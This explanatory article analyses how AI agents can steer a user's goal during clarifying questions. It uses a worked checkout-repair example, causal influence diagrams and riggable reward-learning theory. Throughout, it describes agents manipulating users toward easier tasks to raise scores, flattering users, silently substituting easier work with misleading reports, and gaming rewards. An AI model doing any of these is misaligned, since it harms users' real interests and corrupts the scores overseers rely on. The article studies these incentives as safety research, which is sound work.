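# How AI agents can steer a user's goal while clarifying it

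## What is goal steering during clarification?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as editing code, booking travel, or searching the web and writing a report. When a request is unclear, the agent can question the user before it starts. This exchange, in which the two settle what the agent will do, is called a clarification dialogue. Goal steering is a fault in that dialogue. It occurs when the agent moves the user's goal toward something it can achieve more easily, or on which it will score better, by means other than giving the user relevant and accurate information. The user may leave the dialogue content, even though she has agreed to a task she would not have chosen if the agent had asked differently.

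Agents ask clarifying questions because people leave things out of their requests. According to *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a request can differ from the goal behind it because users leave constraints unstated, rely on mistaken assumptions, or struggle to put their preferences into words. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clients who commission new software on the freelance marketplace Upwork typically begin with a request that omits critical functions and interfaces. Some omission is sensible. A request for a picture that specified every detail might have to grow to the scale of the picture, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) notes. People therefore say what seems essential, and the agent must guess the rest or ask.

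An agent that guesses wrong about what the user wants wastes work. NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent*, a documentation page for a research agent, gives this as the reason for asking first, because deep research takes a lot of time and computation. But questions also take up the user's time and attention. Huang and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different hours. Asking about the user's favourite airline would teach the agent something but wouldn't help it choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice. Both they and M R and colleagues treat a question as a way to get information, worth asking when the answer improves the result enough. That account assumes that the goal exists before the question and that asking doesn't change it, but when asking can change the goal, steering becomes possible.

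### The checkout example

The owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to "fix our checkout failures". When her customers press the payment button, the page hangs until it times out.

Her request has at least two reasonable readings. The agent could find out why payments fail and fix the cause. That means reading logs, reproducing an intermittent fault, and perhaps working out how the shop's software connects to the payment provider, with no guarantee of success. Or the agent could add an error message and a retry button, so that customers know when a payment fails and can try again. This is quick, and the button is almost certain to work as designed.

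The easy reading is reasonable, because shops do need clear error messages. But it leaves payments failing, and the button may do harm. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which a checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a retry module. The agent could have seen in the request logs that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, in which case a customer who tries again pays twice.

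Suppose the agent asks the shop owner one question before it changes the code. A neutral version might be, "Do you want me to find and fix the cause of the failed payments, or give customers a way to recover when a payment fails? The fix could take much longer, and I can't promise to find the cause. The recovery option is quick, but payments would keep failing." A leading version might be, "Most shops solve this with a clear error message and a retry button, and I can have both live within the hour. Shall I go ahead?"

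Both are clarifying questions, and a busy owner can answer either in a few words. The leading one offers only one reading of the request. It relies on a claim about other shops that the agent has no evidence for, mentions the speed of the retry button but not what the button leaves unfixed, and makes "yes" the easiest reply. The owner says yes, and the agent builds a button that works. She thanks the agent, but payments fail as often as before.

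### Goals, scores and stand-in users

The latent goal is what the user wanted before the dialogue, whether or not she had put it into words. For the shop owner, it is roughly that customers who try to pay should succeed. The stated goal is what the user asks for at a given moment, and it can change during the dialogue. The shop owner first asks the agent to "fix our checkout failures", then asks for a message and a button after the leading question. The agreed goal is the one the user and agent settle on by the end of the dialogue, which the agent then works on. Here it is also the message and the button.

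The latent goal is the least definite of these. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a novice hiker shopping for boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so has no preference about it for an agent to uncover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further, arguing from decades of research on decisions that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so asking already influences what they prefer. The shop owner, for example, may never have considered whether she would accept a slower checkout in return for a more reliable one. Her latent goal also doesn't include everything the job requires. Liu and colleagues distinguish the user's understanding of a task from its true requirements, which the project itself determines. One such requirement is that the shop charge each order exactly once, even if its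 owner has never thought about it.

The score is the number that the agent is trained or selected to raise. It could be the owner's rating out of five, or an automatic check that the retry button appears and responds. M R and colleagues withhold details from a full description of a picture and score the assistant on the share it recovers. This score measures the agent against the latent goal, while the button check measures it against the agreed goal and would give the same result however the owner had arrived at that goal.

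Training can require ratings for far more dialogues than people have time to read. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give, and use its output as the score. A reward model for the shop's agent might receive the conversation and the agent's closing report, but not the number of payments that failed the following week. It might then give a high score to a quick, friendly exchange that ended in a working button.

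A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in training or testing, usually with a fixed hidden goal. A developer might instruct one to act as a shop owner who wants the cause of the failures repaired, then let the agent question it thousands of times. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that holds a full profile of the user and either answers from it or replies that it does not know. M R and colleagues instruct theirs never to volunteer a detail that the assistant has not asked about. Li and colleagues keep the complete requirements fixed and add a supervising model that checks every reply from the simulated client before the coding agent sees it. Simulated users like these work well for testing whether an agent can discover a goal, but they are less like the busy shop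 owner, who might say yes to the first sensible proposal. A few designs let the user's mind change. The simulated user of Liu and colleagues starts with a partial or mistaken understanding and updates it after seeing what the delivered work does.

### Revealing, revising and steering

During clarification, the user may simply reveal what she wanted all along. When the agent asks the neutral question, the shop owner replies that she wants the cause found because she has been losing orders for weeks. Her answer makes the request more precise without changing her goal.

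The owner may also revise her goal after learning something true. Suppose the agent reads the logs first and reports that nearly every failure comes from one payment plug-in, which the provider will withdraw next month. The owner can check the provider's notice herself. She decides that repairing the plug-in would be wasted effort and asks for an error message and a retry button, with a safeguard against double charges, to use until the replacement arrives. Changes like this are ordinary and often welcome. The novice hiker forms a view on tread once someone explains that it affects which terrain she can safely walk. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, observe that people may discover which distinctions matter to them only after seeing how a system has applied their description. An agent that held these people to their first descriptions would serve them badly.

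In the steered dialogue, the owner also ends up with a retry button, but she learns nothing about her shop. The agreed goal can be nearly the same in both cases, so we have to look at the conversation to tell whether the owner revised her goal or the agent steered it.

Steering can also build up over several questions. The agent might ask what colour the retry button should be, then how the error message should be worded, then where on the page it should appear. Each question is harmless, but they all presuppose the small task. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance from a system can steer users toward particular dimensions of what they are describing. An agent can also steer through the answers it offers. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a tool that its Claude models use to ask multiple-choice clarifying questions when a task has several valid approaches, and the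 model writes the options. If the options were three designs for a retry button, the shop owner would be asked only which design they preferred.

Every question has some influence on the user. Kanwal and Tran hold that systems which structure an interaction are never neutral, and even the neutral question above divides the owner's problem into two options she had not named. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree. Steering is influence in a particular direction, toward what the agent finds easier or scores better on. An agent that talked every shop owner into a deep repair, even though this was more work for the agent and didn't improve its score, would be influencing them, perhaps badly, but not steering them in this sense. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an agent that says only true things but mentions only the facts that favour the button.

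### Steering without intention

An agent can do this without wanting anything, planning to change the shop owner's latent goal, or even representing that goal. During training, a model produces many opening questions to similar requests, some even-handed and some leaning toward the small task. Each dialogue gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did before a high score. If leaning questions tend to lead to easy tasks, and easy tasks to good ratings, leaning questions become more common. Selection can have the same effect without further training, as when a company tries two sets of instructions for its agent and keeps whichever gets better ratings.

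Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish a system's incentive for a behaviour from its intent. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training or decreases its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system may have an incentive but never act on it, for instance because its training was too short or its data too limited. Incentives can also come from sources other than a score for pleasing users. A model trained to imitate human writing may pick up manipulative habits from it, so Carroll and colleagues look for incentives in the whole training setup, including the data as well as the objective. A model could learn to ask the leading checkout question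 by imitating support staff who are eager to close a ticket.

Carroll and colleagues name two further features that definitions of manipulation draw on, covertness (how unaware the person is of the attempt to influence her) and harm. Steering requires neither, since the shop owner might see that the agent is steering her toward the button, and the button might happen to suit her best.

A similar worry about recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed, predates today's conversational agents. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content exists for them. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. A recommender can do this only through what it displays, whereas an agent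 clarifying a goal can ask the user outright to settle on one.

### Flattery, silent substitution and failure to ask

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, praises the user's existing view without changing it. The shop owner says the payment provider must be to blame, and the agent agrees, although the logs contain evidence that her own software is at fault. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that training on people's judgements of which reply is better rewards agreeing with users and validating their framing. The same judgements could also reward steering, and an agent can flatter and steer at the same time. For example, if the owner wonders whether she needs a full repair or just a better error message, an agent that warmly praises the second idea is using flattery to steer her towards it.

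In silent substitution, the owner and the agent agree on one task, but the agent does an easier one. For example, they agree to repair the cause of the failures, but the agent adds a retry button and reports the failures fixed. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) are both about reports in which coding agents omit or misstate what they did. Someone can catch a substitution by comparing the agreed goal with the delivered software. They can't catch steering this way, because the agent delivered what the owner had agreed to.

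An agent that doesn't ask for clarification chooses an interpretation of the request and starts work. This is sometimes right because, as Liu and colleagues stress, an agent can often infer what a task requires from the project's code and records. But when the missing information lies with the user, guessing takes the decision away from her. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support their users' agency, generally counts a clarifying question as supportive, but deducts four points out of ten if the question misses the most critical unknown. The questions about colour and wording would lose those points. The leading checkout question is harder to fault under that rule because it concerns what the agent doesn't know, which is which of the two repairs the owner wants. If the agent had built the button without asking, she could object that she never requested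 it, but after the leading question the transcript shows that she agreed to it.

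## When does an agent's score reward steering the goal?

Training on a score favours the leading checkout question over the neutral one only if the leading question brings in a higher score. Four conditions together produce that result:

1. The score depends on the agreed goal. The agent does well if it delivers what the user settled on, whatever that was.
2. The agent's questions affect which goal the user settles on.
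3. The possible goals differ in how well the agent can score on them.
4. Training credits a question with the result that comes later, once the agent has done the work.

Take away any one of them and the agent gains nothing by moving users toward easier work.

### The checkout example in numbers

In an invented example, many shop owners send an agent the same request, "fix our checkout failures". Of every 100 owners, 70 want the agent to find and repair the cause, and 30 want a quick fix, which is an error message with a retry button. The agent succeeds at the repair 40% of the time and at the quick fix 95% of the time. An automatic check gives it 1 point if it delivers what the owner agreed to and 0 if it doesn't.

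After the neutral question, each owner agrees to what she already wanted. The average score is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.565.

The leading question moves 40 of the 70 owners from the repair to the quick fix, which leaves 30 with the repair and 70 with the quick fix. The average score is now 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.785.

All of the 0.22 gain comes from the 40 owners who moved, because the agent's chance of scoring with each of them rose from 40% to 95%. The agent is no better at fixing checkouts than before. Theorists of goal learning would call this dialogue riggable, because the agent's choice of question changes, on average, which goal it pursues.

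In the same example, removing a condition removes the reward for steering. If the check compares the work with what each owner wanted before the dialogue, the agent scores zero for the 40 owners who were swayed, however well the button works, and the leading question lowers the average from 0.565 to 0.405. If the wording of the question sways nobody, both questions score 0.565. If the agent succeeds at both jobs 70% of the time, it averages 0.70 whatever the owners agree to. If training scores the question before the agent does any work, the score used to adjust the question leaves out the extra 0.22.

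Most of the conditions are matters of degree. The gain equals the share of owners who move multiplied by the gap between the two success rates, here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. An agent that succeeded at the repair 80% of the time would gain only 0.06 from the same leading question. With the original success rates, an agent that moved all 70 owners would gain 0.385. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a system has little reason to change people it barely affects, but often has reason to change those it can easily influence, because its reward usually depends on what they do.

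### Control incentives and causal influence diagrams

A developer can check for part of this before training by drawing the system as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for the score it learns to raise, and structure nodes for the other variables that matter.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that earns clicks by choosing posts to show a user. The system chooses the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect her clicks directly, because some suit her better than others, and indirectly, by changing her opinions. The designers want the system to show posts that match her interests, but they don't want it to polarise her so that her clicks become easier to predict.

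An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its score by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues, who call this an "instrumental control incentive", prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because no arrow runs from the posts back to them. The system might earn more clicks if users had started with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they started with.

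*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, explains that the system has an incentive to influence users' opinions because the posts affect the opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues see little hope of breaking the first link. The designers can break the second by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the original opinions would predict, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

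For a clarification dialogue, the decision node is the agent's question. The latent goal exists before the dialogue and shapes the request, which the agent sees when it chooses its question. The latent goal and the question both have arrows to the agreed goal. The agreed goal has an arrow to the agent's work, and the work has an arrow to the score. The agreed goal also has an arrow directly to the score, because the check compares the work with what the owner agreed to.

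The agreed goal takes the place of the influenced opinions in the earlier diagram. It lies on a path from the question to the score, so this diagram allows a control incentive over it. The latent goal takes the place of the original opinions, and the diagram allows no control incentive over it, because a question can't change what a shop owner wanted before she heard it. This holds even though the agent would score better if every shop owner had wanted a retry button from the start.

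The formal definition of a control incentive asks what would happen to the score if only one variable changed. Take any policy that achieves the best possible score. Keep the agent's decision as it is, but give the variable the value it would have had under some other decision. There is a control incentive if the expected score changes:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

U is the score, X is the variable and d is the other decision. In the checkout example, the best policy for the completion check is to ask the leading question, which scores 0.785. If the agent still asks that question but each owner has the goal she would have agreed to after the neutral question, the score falls to 0.565. Because the scores differ, the agent has a control incentive over the agreed goal.

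That alone is not an incentive to steer. A recommender's designers might want it to leave people's opinions alone, but an agent clarifying a request has to change the agreed goal, since even the neutral question turns a vague request into a definite task. If a check judged the work by the latent goal, a path would still run from the question through the agreed goal and the work to the score, but the agent would gain by bringing the agreed goal closer to what the owner wanted. The agent can raise its score by steering when the agreed goal also sets the standard for success and some goals are easier than others. The diagram can show the arrow from the agreed goal to the score, but not how difficult each goal is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships.

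An agent can also influence a goal with no incentive to do so. An agent scored only on the brevity of its questions might learn to ask "Add a retry button?" and accidentally change what many owners want. In other cases the incentive exists, but the agent never learns to act on it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use two terms that don't require intention. They call tampering with users "learnable" when the incentive exists, and say that a system "exploits" it only if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if its actions had no effect on users' preferences.

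### Whether the users lose by it

So far the example has counted only the agent's points. To count what the owners get, suppose each owner values a result she wanted at 10, a working quick fix she didn't want at 3, and a failed attempt at 0.

After the neutral question, the average value is 5.65. After the leading question, the 30 owners who still get the repair contribute 0.3 × 0.40 × 10 = 1.20, the 30 who always wanted the button contribute 0.3 × 0.95 × 10 = 2.85, and the 40 who moved contribute 0.4 × 0.95 × 3 = 1.14, for a total of 5.19. The leading question therefore raises the completion score by 39% but lowers the value to users by 8%.

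Steering users toward a goal the agent is more likely to achieve may help them, because a very likely modest improvement can be better than a small chance of the ideal one. Whether it helps depends on how much the user values each result. An owner who switches to the quick fix gives up a 40% chance of something worth 10, which is worth 4 on average, for a 95% chance of the quick fix. She breaks even if the quick fix is worth 4 ÷ 0.95, or about 4.2, and gains if it is worth more. If the unwanted quick fix were worth 6, the leading question would raise the average value from 5.65 to 6.33. The break-even value also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failed repair wasted a week of the owner's time, the quick fix could be worth a little less than 4.2 and still be the better choice.

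So moving users to easier goals does not always harm them. But the completion score rises by the same 0.22 whether the unwanted quick fix is worth 6, 3 or nothing, because the score does not include that value. Training on it therefore pushes toward the leading question equally strongly whether the shift hurts or helps users.

Owners also differ in how much they value a working button. Suppose 20 of the 40 who moved would value it at 8 and the other 20 at only 1. The average is 4.5, a little above the break-even, so moving all 40 leaves them slightly better off as a group, at 4.28 each instead of 4.00. If the agent instead told them the odds and let them choose, the owners who valued the button at 8 would take it and get 7.6 on average, while the others would hold out for the repair and get 4.0. The average across all 40 would be 5.8, compared with 4.28 from the leading question. Owners do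 better this way because they can weigh the odds against what the button is worth to them, which they know better than the agent does. Yet this honest dialogue has a completion score of 0.675, compared with 0.785 for the leading question, so training on completion would still favour the leading question.

### Comparing scores

Developers use several kinds of score, and the incentive to steer the goal differs between them. The table applies each kind to the checkout example, on a scale from 0 to 1.

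| Score | After the neutral question | After the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Completion check against the agreed goal | 0.565 | 0.785 |
| End-of-task rating, if any working result pleases the owner | 0.565 | 0.785 |
| End-of-task rating, if the owner already knows what the result is worth to her | 0.565 | 0.519 |
| Reward model on each turn, crediting each turn with its own score only | Depends on how the question reads | Depends on how the question reads |
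| Hidden goal fixed in advance, with no partial credit | 0.565 | 0.405 |

An end-of-task rating can fall anywhere between the two versions in the table. The leading question raises the agent's score if the owners it swayed rate a working button above about 4.2 out of 10, the same break-even as before but applied to the rating instead of the real value. An owner for whom the button is worth 3 might still give it a 6 on the afternoon it goes live, before she sees the next week's failed payments. Steering would then raise the agent's rating while making her worse off.

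Simulated users can have the same blind spot by design. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train simulated users to rate every reply from 1 to 5 and write a short private thought about it. They restrict these thoughts to what a user could observe, such as formatting or whether the assistant followed the whole instruction, and exclude judgements a real user wouldn't know enough to make. This makes the ratings more realistic, but it also means a simulated shop owner wouldn't lower the agent's rating for a fault in the payment system that she couldn't see.

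A reward model that scores each turn separately has no access to the later result, so it doesn't reward easy work as such. It may still favour leading questions for other reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines replies that could weaken a user's own judgement, for instance by deciding a question of values for her. It reports that a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored such replies higher than available alternatives that lacked this potential. The paper suggests that people may like these replies in the short term. A confident leading question might score well in the same way. But it could score just as well if it steered the user toward the full repair, so this preference alone doesn't favour steering toward work that is easy for the agent.

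A hidden goal fixed in advance gives the agent a reason to find out what the user wants. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) use ambiguous questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Their training environment picks one interpretation, tells only the simulated user, and compares the user's final answer with the correct answer for that interpretation. The reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for each clarifying question and for each word in the assistant's final reply. A clarifying question therefore raises the expected reward if it improves expected accuracy by more than the penalty. An assistant that talked the user into asking about the men's team would lose accuracy whenever the environment had picked the women's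 team.

This protection depends on how much credit the agent gets for a near miss. If a comparison with the hidden goal gave the unwanted retry button more than about 42% of full credit, steering would again raise the agent's expected score, because a 95% chance of partial credit would beat a 40% chance of full credit. That would be fine if the partial credit matched the button's value to the owner, but a measure of surface similarity doesn't ensure that it does.

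Scores can also distort an agent's questions in ways that have little to do with the goal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user had a hidden goal and revealed the next part of it in response to any vague prompt, so the agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained partly on tasks where it had to question simulated users, and that then asked unnecessary questions in unrelated conversations, so its developers added a penalty for needless follow-ups. Neither account suggests that the agent moved anyone toward an easier task.

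### Credit over several turns

Training on human preferences usually scores a chatbot's replies one at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does little to encourage clarifying questions, because a direct answer tends to look more helpful in the moment than a question does. The benefit of a question comes later, when the user's answer has improved the work. If training doesn't credit the question with that benefit, it doesn't reward the model for asking questions, including leading ones.

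Wu and colleagues make the connection by simulating the rest of the conversation. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user with a goal g continues the dialogue for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of the conversations that follow:

reward for a reply = E[ R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation, given g) ]

R* combines two parts. The first measures how well the final product matches a reference solution for g. The second, which does not depend on g, penalises length and adds a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Wu and colleagues found that, on a document-editing task, this multi-turn reward led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than several rewards based only on the immediate reply. In a study with 201 people writing documents, their method raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the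 time spent by 10.4%.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses a similar idea to label training data. Simulated users answer each candidate question, and the preferred response is whichever question or direct reply leads to the answers those users expected.

Both methods keep the standard for success fixed during the conversation, so a question earns credit for helping the agent meet a goal that the agent didn't choose. If a developer kept the multi-turn reward but replaced g with the agreed goal, the same calculation would give the leading checkout question 0.785 and the neutral one 0.565. Training would then teach the agent to ask questions that steer the user. Dropping multi-turn credit would remove this incentive, but it would also remove much of the agent's reason to ask questions at all.

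Kasirzadeh and Evans show in a simulation how a recommender can gain more clicks later by giving some up early. Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing the other side's articles makes her more likely to click on her own side's, up to a limit of 75%. For left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out their leanings and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This made them more likely to click on the left-wing articles that came later. A system rewarded only for the next click would have gained nothing by doing this once it knew the user's leanings. The researchers built the polarising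 effect into their simulated users, so the result doesn't establish that real people respond this way, but it does show that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an effect when it exists. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step but might over many.

How training assigns credit matters more here than how often the agent gets a score. In Naous and colleagues' setup, simulated users rate every turn, but the assistant learns to maximise the average rating across the conversation. An opening question can therefore get credit for pleasant later turns, including those that were pleasant because the agreed task was easy.

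The same issue arises for agents that learn from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Composer had learned to protect its score with clarifying questions, though it used them to avoid work rather than to change the user's goal. At the time, users typically reacted within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That kind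 of feedback could reward an agent's opening question for everything that followed from it.

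## What goes wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it?

Developers usually have a system learn its goal first and pursue it later. An agent that clarifies a request does both during one task, because its questions help determine the goal it is then scored on. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this arrangement mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where "online" means during the task. Their agents are idealised decision-makers, not language models, and the paper's only conversation is a child asking a parent for career advice. But the failures they derive have counterparts in the checkout dialogue.

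### Learning a goal from a history

In this theory a goal is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything that happened during a task. A history is the record of what the agent did (a) and what it observed (o), in order:

h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₙ oₙ

For the shop's agent, the actions include questions and code changes, and the observations include the owner's replies. A learning process, written ρ, gives the probability of each reward function R once the history is complete:

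P(R | h, ρ)

One such process would make the retry button the goal, with probability 1, in every history where the owner said yes to it.

The definition covers many things that people wouldn't ordinarily call learning. *Reward function learning*, a two-part series of posts on the same theory, describes a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing and sets its speciality by pushing a lever. The robot formally has a learning process because its history determines its goal, but it only "learns" which lever it pushed.

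The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest value:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

Here π is the policy and ξ is the agent's prior, its initial beliefs about how the world works. For each way the task might go, the formula scores the whole task by the goal the agent would end up with. It then averages these scores. A completion check against the agreed goal works the same way.

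Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would make such a process safer. Both use the idea of an environment, μ, which is a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did, including how each person would answer each question. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns goals to environments and reproduces the process exactly:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h, ξ)

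On the right-hand side, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in, so a question can reveal the goal but can't change it.

The weaker property, being unriggable, concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the task, the quantity

Σₕ P(h | history so far, π, ξ) × e(h)

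is the same for every policy π. The agent can then choose how much to find out, but it can't push the expected result toward one goal. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, connects this to the conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability under which a present belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after looking. Someone who looks at a tossed coin moves from 50% to certainty, but has no reason to expect heads more than tails. Someone who turns the coin over by hand does.

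### Asking a parent about a career

In the paper's running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child scores 10 with the banker goal and only 1 with the doctor goal.

The same rule, "ask a parent and adopt the answer", can have either property or neither, depending on what the child believes the parents would say.

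| The child's belief | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | Chance after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

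If a child's parents agree on which career the child should pursue, their view is settled before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. But if the child knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, choosing which parent to ask determines the career. An agent that maximises its score will ask the mother, which earns it 10, rather than the father, which earns it 1.

When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, but no fact about the family settles the goal in advance. Consider a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child becomes certain of banking if she asks her mother, and certain of medicine if she asks her father. For her to be right in both cases, a rule that set the goal from facts about the family would have to assign this family both careers as the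 single correct goal, which is impossible.

In the shop example, the two wordings of the agent's question to the owner play the role of the two parents. In the earlier numbers, 40 of every 100 owners are like the divided family, because they choose the repair after the neutral question but the button after the leading one. Across all owners, the chance of agreeing on the button is 30% after the neutral question and 70% after the leading one, so the process is riggable.

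Suppose there were also 40 contrary owners whom the leading question pushed the other way. The two wordings would then produce the same overall split, and an agent that couldn't tell the owners apart would have an unriggable process. But 80 owners would still end up with a goal that depended on the wording. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that, in the language of experiments, an uninfluenceable process is like one where the agent's decision has no effect on the goal in any individual case, while an unriggable process is like one where the effects average out to zero.

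### A bot that gives away the password

A small increase in an agent's abilities may be enough to make its learning process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues cite Armstrong's example of a bot that guards the private part of an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it judges by whether they type the correct password.

If the bot can only send a fixed request for the password, the process is uninfluenceable, because the request just reveals which users already know the password. If the bot can send any message, it can earn more by telling every user the password and then admitting them when they type it back. The bot is still nominally asking a question, but the reply no longer shows who has the right to enter, because the bot supplied the password.

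The leading checkout question has a similar effect, because the owner's yes only repeats what the agent proposed. Conversational agents are like the second bot because they can send any message. *Reward function learning* describes the difference as looking up the goal on a read-only list versus one the agent can also write to, and it puts "ask the programmer" in the second category.

### Why unriggable is not enough

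A chess example shows how thoroughly an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals without swapping the sides, which would make its goal for the opponent to win.

There is a 50% chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent gains by swapping, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The definition of unriggable covers only the average goal, not which goal goes with which situation.

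A clarifying agent could do the same. Suppose shops with tangled payment code suffer the worst failures, so their owners usually want the cause repaired. Owners of shops with tidy code are usually content with a better error message. Before it opens the code, the agent adopts a style of questioning that reverses these choices. It ends up repairing the tidy code, which is easy, and only improving the error messages in shops with tangled code. The overall share of repairs can stay the same, so a developer who tracked only that share would see nothing wrong.

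The two properties are still mathematically close. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the goal depends only on the environment, then the goal the agent expects to find depends only on its present beliefs about the environment. The agent may sharpen those beliefs by asking another question, but it can't use the question to shift them, on average, in a direction it chooses.

The converse nearly holds. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, perhaps with a different set of possible environments, that gives the same probability of every observation and the same average goal after every history, so an agent would behave identically under both. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 follow-up post, explains this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen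 a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives the answer. If the ghost is as likely to favour banking as each independent parent was, the child has the same chance of hearing "banker" as before, but the goal now depends on a single fact, the ghost's opinion.

The equivalence holds only on average, and the goals that produce it can be peculiar. The paper constructs one version that keeps the four possible families as they are but assigns goals no parent has asked for. When both parents would say banker, the assigned goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. When the parents would disagree, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell whether the father would agree, and the two possible goals average to exactly the banker reward.

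An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. In the follow-up post's example, the child finds one parent's diary before asking. If the diary suggests that the mother favours banking, the odds of "banker" are no longer equal for the two parents, and the child can influence the result by choosing whom to ask. The ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, because it would change the odds for both parents together. A clarifying agent could similarly learn from an owner's old messages that she tends to accept whatever a contractor proposes. Capable agents look for this kind of information before they ask anything, so a process that is unriggable only while they lack it is a weak safeguard.

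### Paying to get an easier goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to score worse on every goal it might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty to the case where the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The child now loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal it adopts. This gives the following possible scores.

| | After asking the mother | After asking the father |
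|---|---|---|
| Measured by the banker goal | 9 | 10 |
| Measured by the doctor goal | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But the agent compares the 9 it gets by asking the mother and becoming a banker with the 1 it gets by asking the father and becoming a doctor, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means choosing a policy when another would certainly have done better by every candidate goal.

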